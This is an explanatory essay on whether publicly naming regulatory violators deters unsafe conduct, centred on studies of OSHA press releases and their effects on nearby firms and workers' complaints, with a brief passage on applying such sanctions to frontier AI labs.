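# How well publicity sanctions deter unsafe conduct, and whether they could discipline AI labs

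## What publicity sanctions are and how they could deter

A publicity sanction penalises a firm by publishing its violation. When a regulator finds that a company has broken a safety, pollution or financial rule, it names the company and the offence in a press release or at a news conference, with or without a fine. In the best-measured case, the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which inspects workplaces and fines violators, told its regional offices in 2009 to issue a press release for fines above a set amount. *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2017) found that other workplaces near a named one went on to break fewer safety rules. Results like that interest regulators because a press release costs far less than an inspection.

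A publicity sanction has no effect until people hear about it, whereas a fine takes money from the violator either way. A publicity sanction also covers only violators, while a mandatory disclosure rule makes every firm in an industry publish the same facts, as American water suppliers must do with the quality of their drinking water. Disclosure rules and ratings, such as the hygiene grade in a restaurant window, reveal good news as well as bad. The slides of a later talk, Johnson (2022), also titled *Regulation by Shaming*, give two reasons why an agency might want to publicize only violators: journalists are more likely to cover a story about a bad actor, and firms that haven't been named start to worry about their own reputations.

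Press criticism can also hurt a company's reputation with no regulator involved. *Newsweek* once ran a list of the least green companies in America, and campaigners in the 1990s criticized clothing brands over sweatshops. No official body had found a violation in those cases, so the companies could dispute the facts. In *The Use of Publicity as a Criminal Sanction Against Business Corporations* (1971), the legal scholar Brent Fisse calls publicity a "formal" sanction when a court or agency orders it after deciding that the firm is responsible, and "informal" when the press reports a case at its own discretion. An OSHA press release has features of both, since officials write it after setting the fine but local editors decide whether to publish it.

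### Early uses and early studies

Courts used publicity against businesses long before anyone tried to measure its effect. England's Bread Act of 1822 allowed magistrates to publish the name, address and offence of a baker who adulterated his bread, and to pay for the newspaper notice out of the fine. Jeremy Bentham, whom Fisse cites, wrote that people thought the notice a harsher punishment than the fine. Australia's Black Marketing Act of 1942 required convicted traders to display a notice at their place of business for at least three months. In 1945 an Adelaide magistrate ordered a car dealer that had overcharged by about £76 to display one for six months, with a heading in two-inch type.

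The lawyer Louis Brandeis, later a Supreme Court justice, famously called sunlight "the best of disinfectants". In *Other People's Money*, Brandeis (1913) proposed a disclosure rule rather than a sanction: every investment banker, honest or not, would have to print his commission for selling securities in each circular and advertisement. His insistence that the facts reach the investor, in "good, large type", applies equally to naming violators. He thought a statement that sat in a government office would achieve almost nothing.

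Sixty years later the law professor Ernest Gellhorn made the first broad survey of how US federal agencies used bad publicity, based on interviews with officials and affected firms. In *Adverse Publicity by Administrative Agencies* (1973), he distinguished publicity that warns the public of a danger from publicity that punishes or deters, but acknowledged that one release often does both. His most striking example is the Cost of Living Council, which ran President Nixon's wage and price controls. In 1971 the president asked companies not to raise dividends, though his order did not legally cover them. When six large firms seemed to go ahead anyway, the Council sent telegrams to their chief executives, and its acting chairman read out the text at a televised news conference. Five of the six backed down at a meeting in Washington, and the sixth gave in four days later. The Council also sent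 telegrams to 1,250 of the largest US corporations asking for a written promise to cooperate, and there were no further dividend increases during the wage and price freeze.

It looks as if some telegrams deterred a thousand firms. This is weak evidence that naming itself deters, because the 1,250 firms also received a direct request from the government during what the country was treating as an emergency. Naming can also accuse firms wrongly, as the Council did when it named six firms and later conceded that two of them had not raised their dividends. The same year, the Environmental Protection Agency named 35 industrial polluters and suggested that criminal charges would follow in many or all of the cases, but the Justice Department took no action in 30 of them.

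Gellhorn wrote his study for the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure. The Conference then urged agencies to publish rules for their own publicity, but in 2011 the law professor Nathan Cortez found that most had not. Cortez also writes in *Adverse Publicity by Administrative Agencies in the Internet Era* that courts remain very reluctant to review such announcements, so a wrongly named firm can do little except publish its own account.

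Fisse and the criminologist John Braithwaite then asked what publicity does to the companies themselves. *Impact of Publicity on Corporate Offenders* (1983) relied mainly on interviews at 17 transnational corporations that had gone through a public scandal. Few had lost money over it, but executives said that the company and its managers had lost prestige, morale had fallen, the crisis had taken time from ordinary work, and some executives had been humiliated in the witness box. Every company made at least one worthwhile reform, usually piecemeal, although courts had convicted only five. The study had no comparison group of similar companies without a scandal, and executives have reasons to say they learned from the experience, so the 17 cases cannot establish how much reform the publicity caused. They do make it plausible that a company can fear publicity for reasons other than losing money.

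### When a firm complies

Economists usually treat compliance as a comparison of costs, an approach that goes back to Becker's 1968 work on crime. In its simplest form, a firm obeys a rule when

C < p(F + R)

where C is what compliance costs, p is the chance that the regulator catches a violation, F is the fine, and R is the reputational penalty: whatever the firm loses, over and above fines and damages, because customers, workers, investors or business partners react to the news.

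Suppose a small factory could guard a dangerous machine for $2,000 a year. OSHA and its state counterparts inspected fewer than one in a hundred workplaces in 2016, so assume the factory has a 1 percent chance each year of being caught and fined $40,000. The expected fine is $400 a year, so a factory that cares only about money leaves the machine unguarded. Now suppose a press release about the violation would also cost the factory $200,000 in higher wages, lost orders and staff who leave. The expected cost of a violation rises to 0.01 × ($40,000 + $200,000) = $2,400 a year, and guarding the machine becomes cheaper. This is true whenever the publicity would cost the factory more than $160,000. To get the same result without publicity, the regulator would have to raise the fine above $200,000 or inspect more than five times as often.

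The example assumes that the news always gets out. If the chance that a release appears and people notice it is only 50%, the expected cost falls to 0.01 × ($40,000 + $100,000) = $1,400, and the machine stays unguarded. R probably depends on the factors Gellhorn lists as giving publicity its force: how strongly the public disapproves of the conduct, how much the firm needs a good name, how far the reaction spreads beyond the offence, and how likely the news is to reach anyone. Fisse noted that the American press ignored many Federal Trade Commission releases as trivial.

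Fisse also raised the objection that, if the aim is to make a violation expensive, the law could simply raise the fine. Legislators and judges dislike large fines, but he argued that they would resist equally expensive publicity too. He thought the better case for publicity rested on prestige, which companies value for its own sake. He also acknowledged that a company can fight back. When the US government brought antitrust action against the A&P grocery chain, the chain's publicist filled newspapers, shop windows and grocery bags with warnings that food prices would rise. Unlike a fine, which is a known sum, R can only be guessed at, and the firm can spend money to reduce it.

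### How one naming could change other firms

*Specific deterrence* is the effect of a sanction on the later conduct of the firm that received it. *General deterrence*, or *spillover*, is the effect on firms that received no sanction. For a cheap tool like a press release, general deterrence offers the larger benefit. It depends on *peer firms*, which are close enough to the named firm, by industry or location, to learn of the naming and fear being named themselves. Because a peer firm has not been sanctioned, the naming can affect it only by changing its managers' beliefs about p, F and R or the number of people watching it.

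Most people think of publicity as working through R, by giving outsiders new information to act on. Workers are the obvious audience for a safety violation. Johnson cites an experiment in which workers told about the hazards of their jobs wanted higher pay and became likelier to quit. Customers may react as well: BP's sales volumes and margins fell significantly in the weeks after its 2010 oil spill. Business partners may read a violation as a sign of labour trouble and poor quality. Investors may sell, though a VoxEU column on British financial enforcement reports that share prices fell by far more than the fine only when the misconduct hurt the firm's own trading partners. Peer firms see or imagine these reactions and fix their own problems before they are publicized.

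Publicity can also work through the regulator's reputation. OSHA inspects so few workplaces that many managers may hardly know it is active, and a report of a $60,000 fine at a nearby plant can raise their estimates of p and F. The release also lists the violations, which gives managers some idea of what inspectors look for. Shimshack and Ward (2005), studying pollution enforcement, found that fining one plant improved compliance elsewhere in the state, while non-monetary sanctions had no detectable effect. If the same holds for workplace safety, naming a firm without fining it would do little through this channel.

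Third, a news story may remind managers that a rule exists. There are hundreds of workplace safety standards, and a well-meaning firm can lose track of some of them. Similar reminders change how people use energy and save money, and they would work on a manager even if no worker or customer saw the story.

Finally, publicity can generate tips. OSHA opens inspections in response to complaints from employees and members of the public, so coverage of one unsafe plant could prompt workers at another to call. Those calls would raise the actual value of p, whatever managers believe it to be. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which polices job discrimination, defended its own publicity partly by saying that it needed the evidence and wanted to encourage private lawsuits.

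Evidence can help distinguish these mechanisms. If publicity deters mainly through workers' reactions, its effect should be largest where workers have bargaining power. If it is purely a reminder, its effect should be about the same everywhere. If tips matter, complaints should rise after a press release.

All of these effects may fade as coverage stops, memories weaken or naming becomes routine, a process known as *attention decay*. A possible early example comes from the National Recovery Administration, a New Deal agency that let only firms in its programme display a blue eagle emblem. At first, few firms could do without the emblem. By early 1935, Fisse reports, losing it frightened only companies that wanted government contracts. The whole programme was in trouble by then, so the emblem's loss of influence may not have been due to attention decay alone. In *Monitoring, Enforcement, &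 Environmental Compliance*, a review for the Environmental Protection Agency, Shimshack (2007) concluded that inspections and fines clearly deter both the firms that receive them and other firms, but that research had only suggested that the effect on other firms decays.

### Measuring the effect

Regulators name the worst firms, so comparing named with unnamed firms means comparing bad records with better ones. Following a named firm over time is not much more reliable, since a company that has just had its worst year will often do better the next year even without being named. Studying peer firms has the same problem if unsafe workplaces cluster in the same towns.

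Violations are also recorded only when someone inspects. A press release could make neighbouring plants safer but also prompt workers at the most dangerous of them to complain. Inspectors would then visit those plants and record more violations, so the release would appear to have backfired. To avoid this, Johnson counted only violations from inspections that OSHA had planned in advance, for reasons unrelated to events at the plant.

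For the choice of whom to name, he used a *regression discontinuity*, a design that compares cases just above and just below a cutoff. OSHA's cutoff was $40,000 in most regions and $45,000 in the rest. An employer with a fine of $41,000 is probably much like one with a fine of $39,000, but only the first is due a press release. The model is

Y = α + γD + f(Pen − c) + ε

Here Y is the number of violations that inspectors later find at a peer firm, Pen is the fine on the original firm and c is the cutoff. D equals 1 if the fine reached the cutoff and 0 if it did not. The term f is a line, with its own slope on each side of the cutoff, that accounts for any effect of the fine's size. α is a constant, ε is random error, and γ is the jump in violations at the cutoff. The design fails if firms or inspectors can steer a fine to one side of the cutoff. OSHA had kept the cutoff internal, and Johnson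 found no bunching of fines on either side and no difference in the firms' earlier characteristics. The estimate holds only near the cutoff, so it may be a poor guide to a $2 million case.

A *difference-in-differences* design compares the change over time in an affected group with the change in an unaffected one. If violations fell from 3.0 to 2.0 per inspection in regions that had just started naming firms, and from 3.0 to 2.7 in regions that had not, the estimated effect would be a drop of 0.7 violations per inspection. This assumes that violations would have changed by the same amount in both groups without the naming, which nobody can observe directly.

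A *randomised trial* needs no such assumption, because chance decides who gets the treatment. Johnson's slides describe an ideal experiment in which OSHA assigns press releases at random among violators. Spillovers complicate even this design, since firms without a press release may read about those that got one. The researcher therefore has to randomise across towns or industries far enough apart that news does not travel between them.

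Even with a clean cutoff, the effect of crossing it differs from the effect of a press release. Some OSHA offices issued releases for fines below the cutoff when a hazard was new, and some large fines never got one because the paperwork came late. Johnson found that crossing the cutoff raised the chance of a release by only 25 to 30 percentage points. If crossing it raised the chance by 25 points and led to 0.5 fewer violations at peer firms, each release that the cutoff brought about would account for 0.5 ÷ 0.25 = 2 fewer violations, provided that crossing it mattered in no other way. The second figure is four times the first, so it matters which one a study reports.

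These methods need many firms, but only a few companies, the frontier AI labs, train the most capable AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, alongside Meta, xAI and some Chinese developers such as DeepSeek. There aren't enough similar labs on either side of a cutoff to measure an effect as Johnson did, so the evidence has to come from other industries and from individual cases. The United States has some eight million workplaces, and a manager may not know what happened at a nearby plant without an OSHA press release. An AI lab hardly needs a regulator's press release to learn that a rival is in trouble, so publicity may deter less by informing peers. The reputational penalty could be larger than for the firms OSHA regulates, because customers who lose trust in one lab can move to another within days, or close to nothing if every lab has the same failing. A regulator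 with so few companies to watch could in principle raise p far above 1 percent, though much of the evidence of a violation would be inside the lab.

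## OSHA press releases: the effect on nearby firms

Until 2009, each of OSHA's ten regional offices decided which fines to announce in a press release. The offices for New England and the Southeast announced fines of at least $40,000, the Midwest office used a cutoff of $100,000, and some offices published almost nothing. In May 2009, OSHA's headquarters introduced a common policy that set the cutoff at $40,000 in seven regions and $45,000 in three. Officials couldn't explain the difference when Matthew Johnson, an economist now at Duke University, asked them about it. Either cutoff limited publicity to the worst cases, since the average fine was about $4,600 and only about 1% of inspections led to a fine above the cutoff.

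A case from just before the change shows the publicity a firm could expect. OSHA inspected a poultry processing plant in Gainesville, Georgia, in January 2009, fined it $73,275 in April, and immediately issued a press release. In it, OSHA first suggested that the plant was not committed to protecting its workers, then listed the violations, including missing guardrails and flexible cords used in place of fixed wiring. *The Gainesville Times* ran the story the same day.

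OSHA sent its releases to newspapers near the workplace and to the industry's trade publications. It never publicly announced the 2009 rule, so managers could learn of it only from a release or from someone who had read one. David Michaels, who headed the agency from 2009 to 2017, called the approach "regulation by shaming", and officials hoped it would deter other companies in the same industry and area. The Trump administration ended the policy in 2017, according to Insurance Journal's *How Shaming Works to Improve Workplace Safety* (2020).

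### The estimate for nearby firms

Johnson defined a firm's peers as workplaces in the same broad sector, such as construction or manufacturing, within 5 km. He then compared inspectors' findings over the three years after the fine at peers of firms on either side of the cutoff.

In Johnson's December 2017 draft, peers of firms just above the cutoff had 0.45 fewer violations per inspection than peers of firms just below it. Crossing the cutoff raised the chance of a press release by 26 percentage points. Dividing 0.45 by 0.26, using unrounded figures, gives 1.72 fewer violations for each release caused by crossing the cutoff. Peers of firms just below the cutoff averaged 2.36 violations, so a release reduced violations by 73%.

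The final version, published in the *American Economic Review* in June 2020, also reports 73%, but from slightly different numbers. Johnson's online appendix gives 0.40 fewer violations above the cutoff, a 24 percentage point increase in the chance of a release, and 1.68 fewer violations per release, against an average of 2.3. He had trimmed the sample slightly, starting with fines from October 2009 instead of August.

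The 73% estimate is very imprecise. The standard error on the 1.68 is 0.64, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.4 to 2.9 fewer violations, or from less than 20% of the average to more than 100%. The evidence that releases had some effect is considerably stronger than the evidence about its size.

Several checks support the idea that publicity caused the difference. In the 2017 draft, Johnson repeated the comparison at $25,000, $30,000, $55,000 and $65,000, where OSHA had no rule about press releases, and found no jump in violations at any of these amounts. He also examined 2002 to 2007, when only New England and the Southeast used the $40,000 cutoff. In those two regions, crossing $40,000 raised the chance of a release by 20 percentage points, and peers had 0.34 fewer violations. In the other regions, it raised the chance by about one percentage point, and peers had 0.04 fewer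 violations, which is indistinguishable from zero. A fine of $40,000 therefore seems to affect other firms only when it triggers publicity. The figures for New England and the Southeast also imply 0.34 ÷ 0.20 = 1.7 fewer violations per release, almost exactly the later national estimate, which covers different years.

The main estimate covers every later inspection of a peer, including those that followed a complaint or an accident. When Johnson kept only the inspections OSHA had planned in advance, the drop in violations at the cutoff barely changed in the 2017 draft (0.65 against 0.63, using a wider range of fines than the main estimate). In the published appendix, a release reduced peers' fines by about 45% across all inspections and by about 43% in the planned ones, though the second figure falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. Other changes to the method,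 such as controlling for each state or using zip codes to define peers, gave drops of 0.35 to 0.78 violations at the cutoff.

The estimated effect shrank across versions of the study. In the earliest, *Does Publicizing Enforcement Deter Future Crime?* (Johnson 2013), peers in the same zip code as a fined firm had 41% fewer violations if the fine was above the cutoff. The same comparison works out at 26% in the 2017 draft and 21% in the published appendix. The headline figure, a 73% drop per press release, is nevertheless larger than in 2013 because Johnson later divided by the jump in the chance of a release at the cutoff. In 2013 he had guessed from a sample of cases that this jump was 50 to 75 points. When he later matched inspections to OSHA's online archive of press releases, the jump was about half as large, which roughly doubles the effect attributed to each release. With the early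 guess, the published drop of 0.40 violations would be a fall of 23% to 35% per release. The full match is clearly the better measurement, but if the archive is missing some of the releases that OSHA's offices issued, the true jump is larger and 73% is too high.

### Distance and industry

The published appendix repeats the estimate for wider circles around the named workplace:

| Peers within | Fewer violations per release | Average violations | Fall |
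|---|---|---|---|
| 5 km | 1.68 | 2.3 | 73% |
| 10 km | 0.84 | 2.3 | 36% |
| 25 km | 0.81 | 2.2 | 37% |
| 50 km | 0.66 | 2.2 | 30% |

Each circle includes the smaller ones, so the 50 km figure averages the effect on workplaces close to the named firm with the effect on those farther away. In the 2017 draft, Johnson also split the area into separate rings. Violations fell in every ring, including the one from 25 to 50 km, and the estimated reduction shrank steadily with distance. The differences between the rings were small enough to be due to chance, so the evidence that the effect reached 50 km is stronger than the evidence for any particular rate of decline.

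Industry mattered much more than distance. The estimated effect on workplaces in other sectors was essentially zero at every distance, even within 5 km. Managers there could read the same local newspaper, so a story about OSHA apparently wasn't enough by itself to change their behaviour. Johnson attributes this to firms learning mostly from others in their own industry. OSHA's standards and its chance of visiting also differ a lot between industries, so a shop manager who reads about a foundry has little reason to expect that OSHA will inspect his shop next.

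### One release and 210 inspections

The 2017 draft equates one press release with at least 40 inspections, and the published article equates it with 210. The number rose because Johnson counted the effect over a wider area, not because the effect on each peer had grown.

Both figures use an earlier estimate, by Ko, Mendeloff and Gray, that an OSHA inspection reduces violations at the same workplace's next inspection by 28% to 48%. In the draft, Johnson treated a 73% fall as two to three times as large as that, though the exact ratios are 1.5 and 2.6. OSHA made about 20 later inspections in the average group of peers within 5 km, so he calculated that it would have needed at least 2 × 20 = 40 extra inspections to match one release. He said this was probably an underestimate because it ignored firms further away.

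Johnson's published estimate that one press release improves compliance as much as 210 inspections includes firms up to 50 km away. He told the magazine *Safety+Health* that OSHA carried out about 311 inspections of same-industry workplaces within that distance in the three years after a typical release. Violations fell by 30%, while an inspection reduces them by 48%, the top of the range given earlier. These rounded inputs give 311 × 0.30 ÷ 0.48 = 194, close to his 210. The same method gives only about 30 inspections for workplaces within 5 km, so most of the 210 comes from modest improvements at many workplaces that are fairly far away. The 50 km estimate is also uncertain, and its 95% interval would allow anything from about 50 to 340 inspections.

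Johnson's comparison favors press releases in one respect, because it counts a release's effect on other firms but an inspection's effect only on the inspected workplace. Fines can deter other firms too, as Shimshack and Ward found for pollution. The effects of many releases also seem unlikely to simply add up. If each had the effect of 210 inspections, about 360 releases would match all 75,000 inspections that OSHA and its state counterparts made in 2016.

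Every press release in the study followed an inspection that found serious violations, so the comparison does not show that an agency could replace inspectors with press officers. The policy made existing inspections go further. Michaels described it in similar terms, saying that OSHA had so few inspectors that it tried to tackle the problem "wholesale rather than retail", using publicity to influence many employers with one case.

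### Accidents and the most dangerous violations

A firm could reduce its violation count by fixing paperwork and leaving dangerous machines alone. Johnson therefore looked separately at the violations that inspectors rated most hazardous and at wilful or repeat violations. In the published appendix, peers of firms above the cutoff had 0.17 fewer of the most hazardous violations, against an average of 0.70, and 0.05 fewer wilful or repeat violations, against an average of 0.12. Peers therefore seem to have fixed hazards that could hurt people.

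To measure injuries, he counted the inspections that OSHA opens when a worker dies or an accident puts three or more in hospital. In the 2017 draft, groups of peers near a firm above the cutoff had 0.13 fewer such inspections over three years than the control group, which averaged 0.26. This drop of about half is barely statistically significant. OSHA's planned inspections did not change in number, so a general drop in inspections cannot explain the result.

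These numbers look too large when converted to effects per release, like the 73%. In the sample that Johnson used for accidents, crossing the cutoff raised the chance of a release by only 19 percentage points. Dividing 0.13 by 0.19 implies that each release prevented about 0.7 serious accidents in a group that would on average have had 0.26. The same division for the most hazardous violations implies that a release eliminated all of them. Areas where crossing the cutoff led to a release may have been more dangerous than average to begin with, which would make the figures more plausible. But chance probably explains much of their size, because when an outcome is rare and the sample small, an estimate usually has to overstate the true effect to reach statistical significance.

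The published version doesn't settle whether the press releases reduced accidents. Its appendix splits the accident data by union strength, and none of the four estimates is statistically significant. Benevit's summary of the published article, *What are the impacts of disclosing workplace safety violations by companies?*, reports that accidents fell most clearly 10 to 25 km from the named workplace, whereas the 2017 draft had found the fall within 5 km. Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy announced that the releases led to fewer worker injuries and deaths. A more careful column in Insurance Journal noted that Johnson lacked the evidence to say how many deaths they had prevented. It is reasonable to infer fewer accidents from fewer dangerous violations, but the direct evidence is weak.

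### The named firms themselves

A press release's effect on the firm it names is harder to measure than its effect on peers, because each release has hundreds of potential peers but only one subject, and OSHA may not inspect that subject again for years. In construction, a contractor's next inspection may also be at a different site. Johnson had to treat two inspections as the same workplace only if the sector and exact coordinates matched, and he added older cases from New England and the Southeast to get a usable sample.

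In the published appendix, firms just above the cutoff had 1.40 fewer violations at later inspections than firms just below it, against an average of 2.54. This is a large and statistically significant specific deterrence effect, but it rests on 468 inspections. When Johnson excluded inspections that followed complaints, referrals or accidents, the difference shrank to 0.64 and was no longer statistically significant, and later fines were, if anything, slightly higher. In the 2013 and 2014 versions, he had found mostly insignificant effects that depended on how wide a range of fines he included. In the abstract of the 2014 version, *Public Safety Announcements*, he claims an effect only on peers. He calls the 2017 results "suggestive", which seems right.

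Publicity might improve safety less at the named firm than at its neighbours. The named firm has already had an inspection and a large fine, which improve compliance without any publicity. And a firm that has lost its reputation may have little to gain by improving if customers and workers won't notice. However, Michaels told *Safety+Health* that the chief executive of DuPont came to see him after a 2015 release in which Michaels criticised the company's safety systems. Four workers had died at DuPont's plant in La Porte, Texas, and OSHA had proposed fines of $273,000. The meeting suggests that publicity reaches the top of a company, though the deaths alone might have prompted the visit.

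### The firm's reputation or the regulator's

Peers may have improved because they feared for their own reputations (a higher R in the compliance formula) or because they now expected OSHA to catch and fine them (a higher p or F). Johnson favours the first explanation and offers three tests.

His first argument in the 2017 draft is that the named firms improved more than firms OSHA had inspected and fined nearly the same amount. Both groups already knew about inspections and fines, so the difference must come from the publicity. The logic is sound, but it depends on the weakest estimate in the study.

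He also checked whether peers fixed the same kinds of violations that the release had publicised. If managers read a release as a sign that OSHA was cracking down on missing guardrails, they should have fixed their guardrails first. In the 2017 draft, violations of the standards that the named firm had broken fell by 0.14 at the cutoff and all other violations fell by 0.54, so most of the improvement was in areas the release had not mentioned. In the published appendix, both groups fell by 0.22, which is 25% of the average for the publicised standards and 15% for the others. Half of the improvement was still in other areas, so peers did more than fix the publicised violations. But unlike the 2017 figures, these leave open the possibility that peers paid the publicised standards special attention.

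Neither version tests whether managers simply learned that OSHA exists, inspects and hands out large fines. A manager who realised this for the first time would fix everything, which is roughly what happened. Michaels thought the releases mainly raised OSHA's visibility. The lack of any effect in other sectors counts somewhat against this explanation, although a manager might reasonably think OSHA was scrutinising only his own industry.

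The most informative test concerns unions, which give workers the power to act on the news. Johnson measured union strength by the share of inspected workplaces in the county that had a union, and separately by whether the state had a right-to-work law. These laws weaken unions by letting workers covered by a union contract refuse to pay dues. He included peers without a union because employers often improve conditions to keep one out.

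In the published appendix, which uses peers within 10 km for this test, a release led to 1.77 fewer violations in counties with more unions, against an average of 2.37, and to no change in counties with fewer. Violations fell by 1.69 in states without right-to-work laws and rose by an insignificant 0.16 in states with them. In the 2017 draft, which used peers within 5 km, the falls in the strongly unionised places were 3.90 and 3.76. Peers there averaged only about 2.5 violations, so falls that large are impossible, and the published figures are more believable.

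If the releases worked only as reminders, or by raising a general fear of inspectors, they should have worked as well in Georgia as in Connecticut. Their larger effect where unions are strong is therefore good evidence that they work partly through firms' reputation with workers. It isn't conclusive, because unions aren't distributed at random. Right-to-work states may have other policies that favour employers, as the draft acknowledges. They also include the federally regulated states of the Southeast, where OSHA had been issuing releases since at least 2002, so some managers there already knew about the threat. And the gap between places with strong and weak unions is only a little over twice its standard error. According to *Three Essays on Nonwage Compensation*, Johnson's (2017) summary of his doctoral work, the dissertation version included neither the union test nor the accident test,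 so he added both after he knew the main result.

Customers, as well as workers, can hurt a firm. A week after an OSHA release described widespread violations at a flavouring manufacturer, Starbucks stopped buying from it. Johnson gave this example in the Duke announcement and suggested that other flavouring makers would want to avoid the same fate. He also said that, according to the former head of OSHA, company lawyers had reported that their clients worried more about a press release than about the fine. Both are anecdotes, and the second is third-hand, but the Starbucks case shows how a reputational penalty could far exceed a $40,000 fine without any union involvement.

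Tips from workers could also have played a part. In 2013 Johnson found no evidence that a release changed how likely OSHA was to inspect peers. Heese and Leonelli (2025) have since examined the tips directly in *The Effects of Regulators Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing*.

### Learning that naming exists

Because OSHA kept the rule internal, the first release that a manager saw carried two pieces of news: a particular firm had broken the rules, and OSHA now published such things. The 2013 version of the study contains a model of the second. Suppose a manager believes that a violation will become public, if inspectors catch it, with probability q. The firm then complies when

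C < p(F + qR)

The factory in the earlier example can guard a machine for $2,000 a year. If the manager has never heard of OSHA naming anyone, q is zero, only the expected fine of $400 counts, and the machine stays unguarded. One story in the local paper might raise q to 0.9. With the same possible loss of $200,000, the expected cost of a violation is then 0.01 × ($40,000 + 0.9 × $200,000) = $2,200, and the factory installs the guard. A second story that raises q to 0.95 increases the expected cost to $2,300 but doesn't change the factory's behavior, because the guard is already installed.

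In Johnson's model the manager also has to guess the cutoff. After seeing n releases his guess is

guess = c* + ψ/n

where c* is the true cutoff and ψ is the error he makes after the first release. The second release corrects half of the original error. The tenth corrects only a ninetieth of it. Each further release therefore matters less, while violations stay below the level they would have had without the policy.

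The 2013 and 2014 versions both report that the effect on peers weakened the longer the policy had been in place, as the model predicts. The 2017 draft does not repeat this test. It shows that the effect of a given release lasted at least three years, but not whether later releases in a region have as much effect as the first.

If much of the effect came from employers discovering the policy, then the 73% figure measures the effect of one more release early in a secret policy. A regulator long known for naming firms should expect less from its next release, though perhaps more from the practice as a whole. Johnson's estimate excludes anything that every employer learned from the policy, because the comparison firms could also read about other named firms. The early figures from New England and the Southeast are the best evidence against a pure novelty effect. Those offices had been publishing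 for years by 2007, and each release still seemed to reduce peers' violations by about as much as the later national estimate.

### How far the study reaches

The study covers 150,000 inspections, but its estimates depend almost entirely on about 75 press releases, which is why the confidence intervals are so wide. In the published data, 371 inspections led to fines in the $10,000 above the cutoff, and crossing it raised the chance of a release by 20 percentage points. So the rule led OSHA to issue about 75 releases in this range that it would not otherwise have issued.

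Johnson could also observe compliance only at workplaces that OSHA inspected. Planned inspections avoid most of this problem, but OSHA aims them at particular industries and hazards, and nobody knows whether the workplaces it skipped improved as much. Construction sites account for more than half of all inspections, and a contractor who improves safety at one site after reading about his own fine at another a few kilometres away could be counted as a peer in these data. Some of the measured spillover would then be specific deterrence.

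The results exclude the more than 20 states that run their own workplace safety agencies. They also exclude two federal regions, including the one for New York and New Jersey, because their offices did not seem to follow the cutoff. Dropping those regions makes sense for estimating the effect of a release, but it means that the results come from offices that carried out the policy, and an agency whose staff ignored it would benefit less.

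Edwin Foulke, who ran OSHA from 2006 to 2008, raised two objections in *Safety+Health*. He doubted that anyone could credit a press release with reducing injuries, because too many other things affect safety. Comparing firms on either side of the cutoff largely resolves this problem for violations, but much less so for injuries, where the numbers are small. He also pointed out that a firm with a hundred minor violations and a $5,000 fine would never appear in a release. The study cannot address this objection, because it compares only firms with fines near the cutoff.

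OSHA is also unusual in how few workplaces it inspects and how low the law caps its fines, so publicity could add a lot to deterrence. Johnson leaves open whether publicizing violations would deter more than ordinary enforcement at an agency like the Environmental Protection Agency, which inspects more often and fines more heavily.

Johnson deposited his data and code in a public archive in 2020, but nobody appears to have published a reanalysis. The accident results and the split by union strength would be the obvious findings to recheck first.

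## OSHA press releases: news coverage, workers' tips and how long the effect lasts

Johnson could measure what inspectors found at nearby firms, but not how workers there reacted to the news. Jonas Heese of Harvard Business School and Sinja Leonelli of New York University have since studied one reaction directly, the filing of safety complaints. Through freedom of information requests, they obtained all of the about 1.1 million safety complaints that OSHA and the state agencies received between January 2003 and June 2023. The researchers call these complaints whistleblower tips. About 22% of federal OSHA's inspections in those years began with one.

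### More tips, and more inspections

Heese and Leonelli used 554 press releases and 359 counties. For each release, they tracked tips about the named firm's industry in the firm's county for six months before and after. They compared these with tips about the same industry in other counties of the same state where OSHA had inspected a firm at about the same time but set a fine below the cutoff.

In September 2013, for example, OSHA publicized a $49,050 fine on Fiberdome, a manufacturer in Jefferson County, Wisconsin, where the cutoff for a press release was $45,000. OSHA had also inspected Mayline, a manufacturer in Sheboygan County, that March, but fined it $27,720 and issued no release. Heese and Leonelli therefore compared the change in tips about manufacturers in Jefferson County with the change in Sheboygan County. A *stacked* difference-in-differences design builds a comparison like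 this for each release and estimates one average effect from all of them. This keeps counties that have already had a release out of other counties' comparison groups.

Tips rose by about 15% after a release. Industries in these counties had averaged 0.79 tips a month, so one release brought in 0.79 × 6 × 0.15 = 0.7 extra tips over six months, or about 400 for all 554 releases. Tips in the two groups of counties had moved together beforehand. The named firms had larger fines than the comparison firms, and a worse inspection might prompt more tips through talk alone. But when Heese and Leonelli compared each named firm only with the comparison firm whose fine was closest, the estimate was 16%.

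The extra tips seem to have been useful. Inspections prompted by tips rose by 14%, about as much as the tips did, and violations and fines from those inspections each rose by 21%. Across all the releases, this comes to about 172 extra inspections, 845 extra violations and $1.89 million in extra fines.

This result and Johnson's finding of fewer violations near a named firm can both be true, because the studies used different measures. Heese and Leonelli counted all the violations that tips brought to light in a county, a total that can rise because inspectors make more visits, while Johnson counted violations per inspection. Dividing the increase in violations by the increase in inspections (1.21 ÷ 1.14) suggests that each tip-driven inspection turned up about 6% more violations than before, a difference small enough to be noise. Tips also send inspectors to the worst workplaces, so the average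 plant could have become safer even if these visits found as many violations as before. Johnson's result held in planned inspections, which tips do not affect.

The extra tips barely raise the chance of getting caught. A 14% rise in a type of inspection that makes up 22% of the total is a 3% rise overall, which may be why Johnson, in early drafts, found no change in how often OSHA inspected peers. For the factory in the earlier example, a 3% rise would lift the expected fine from $400 a year to $412. Tips could still deter if managers overestimate how likely their workers are to call.

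Heese and Leonelli also report that injuries fell by 48% between the seventh and twenty-fourth months after a release, or by about 144 injuries across the sample. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 70%. They attribute the drop to the extra tips, but there were only 172 extra inspections for 554 releases, fewer than one for every three. If injuries fell by close to half, most of the improvement must have come from employers who had no visit, which is closer to the deterrence that Johnson describes.

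### What prompts a worker to call

Workers may not know that they can complain to OSHA, may doubt that it will act, or may fear for their jobs. In an earlier survey by Leonelli of almost 4,000 employees, about half thought that regulators were unwilling or unable to act against companies. Heese and Leonelli split the releases in several ways to see which of these obstacles publicity removes:

| Releases | Rise in tips | Other releases | Rise in tips |
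|---|---|---|---|
| Mention how to complain to OSHA | 19% | Do not mention it | 3% (not significant) |
| Followed an inspection that began with a tip | 37% | Followed another kind of inspection | 9% |
| Received news coverage | 20% | Received none | 1% (not significant) |
| State with stronger unions | 20% | State with weaker unions | 6% (not significant) |
| Firm far from an OSHA office | 35% | Firm near an OSHA office | 9% |

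The gaps for news coverage, inspections that began with a tip, and distance are the most reliable. Those for the complaint line and unions could more easily be due to chance. Workers also seem to learn what counts as a violation, since tips about the hazards in the release rose by 35% and tips about other hazards did not rise significantly, although that test had no comparison counties.

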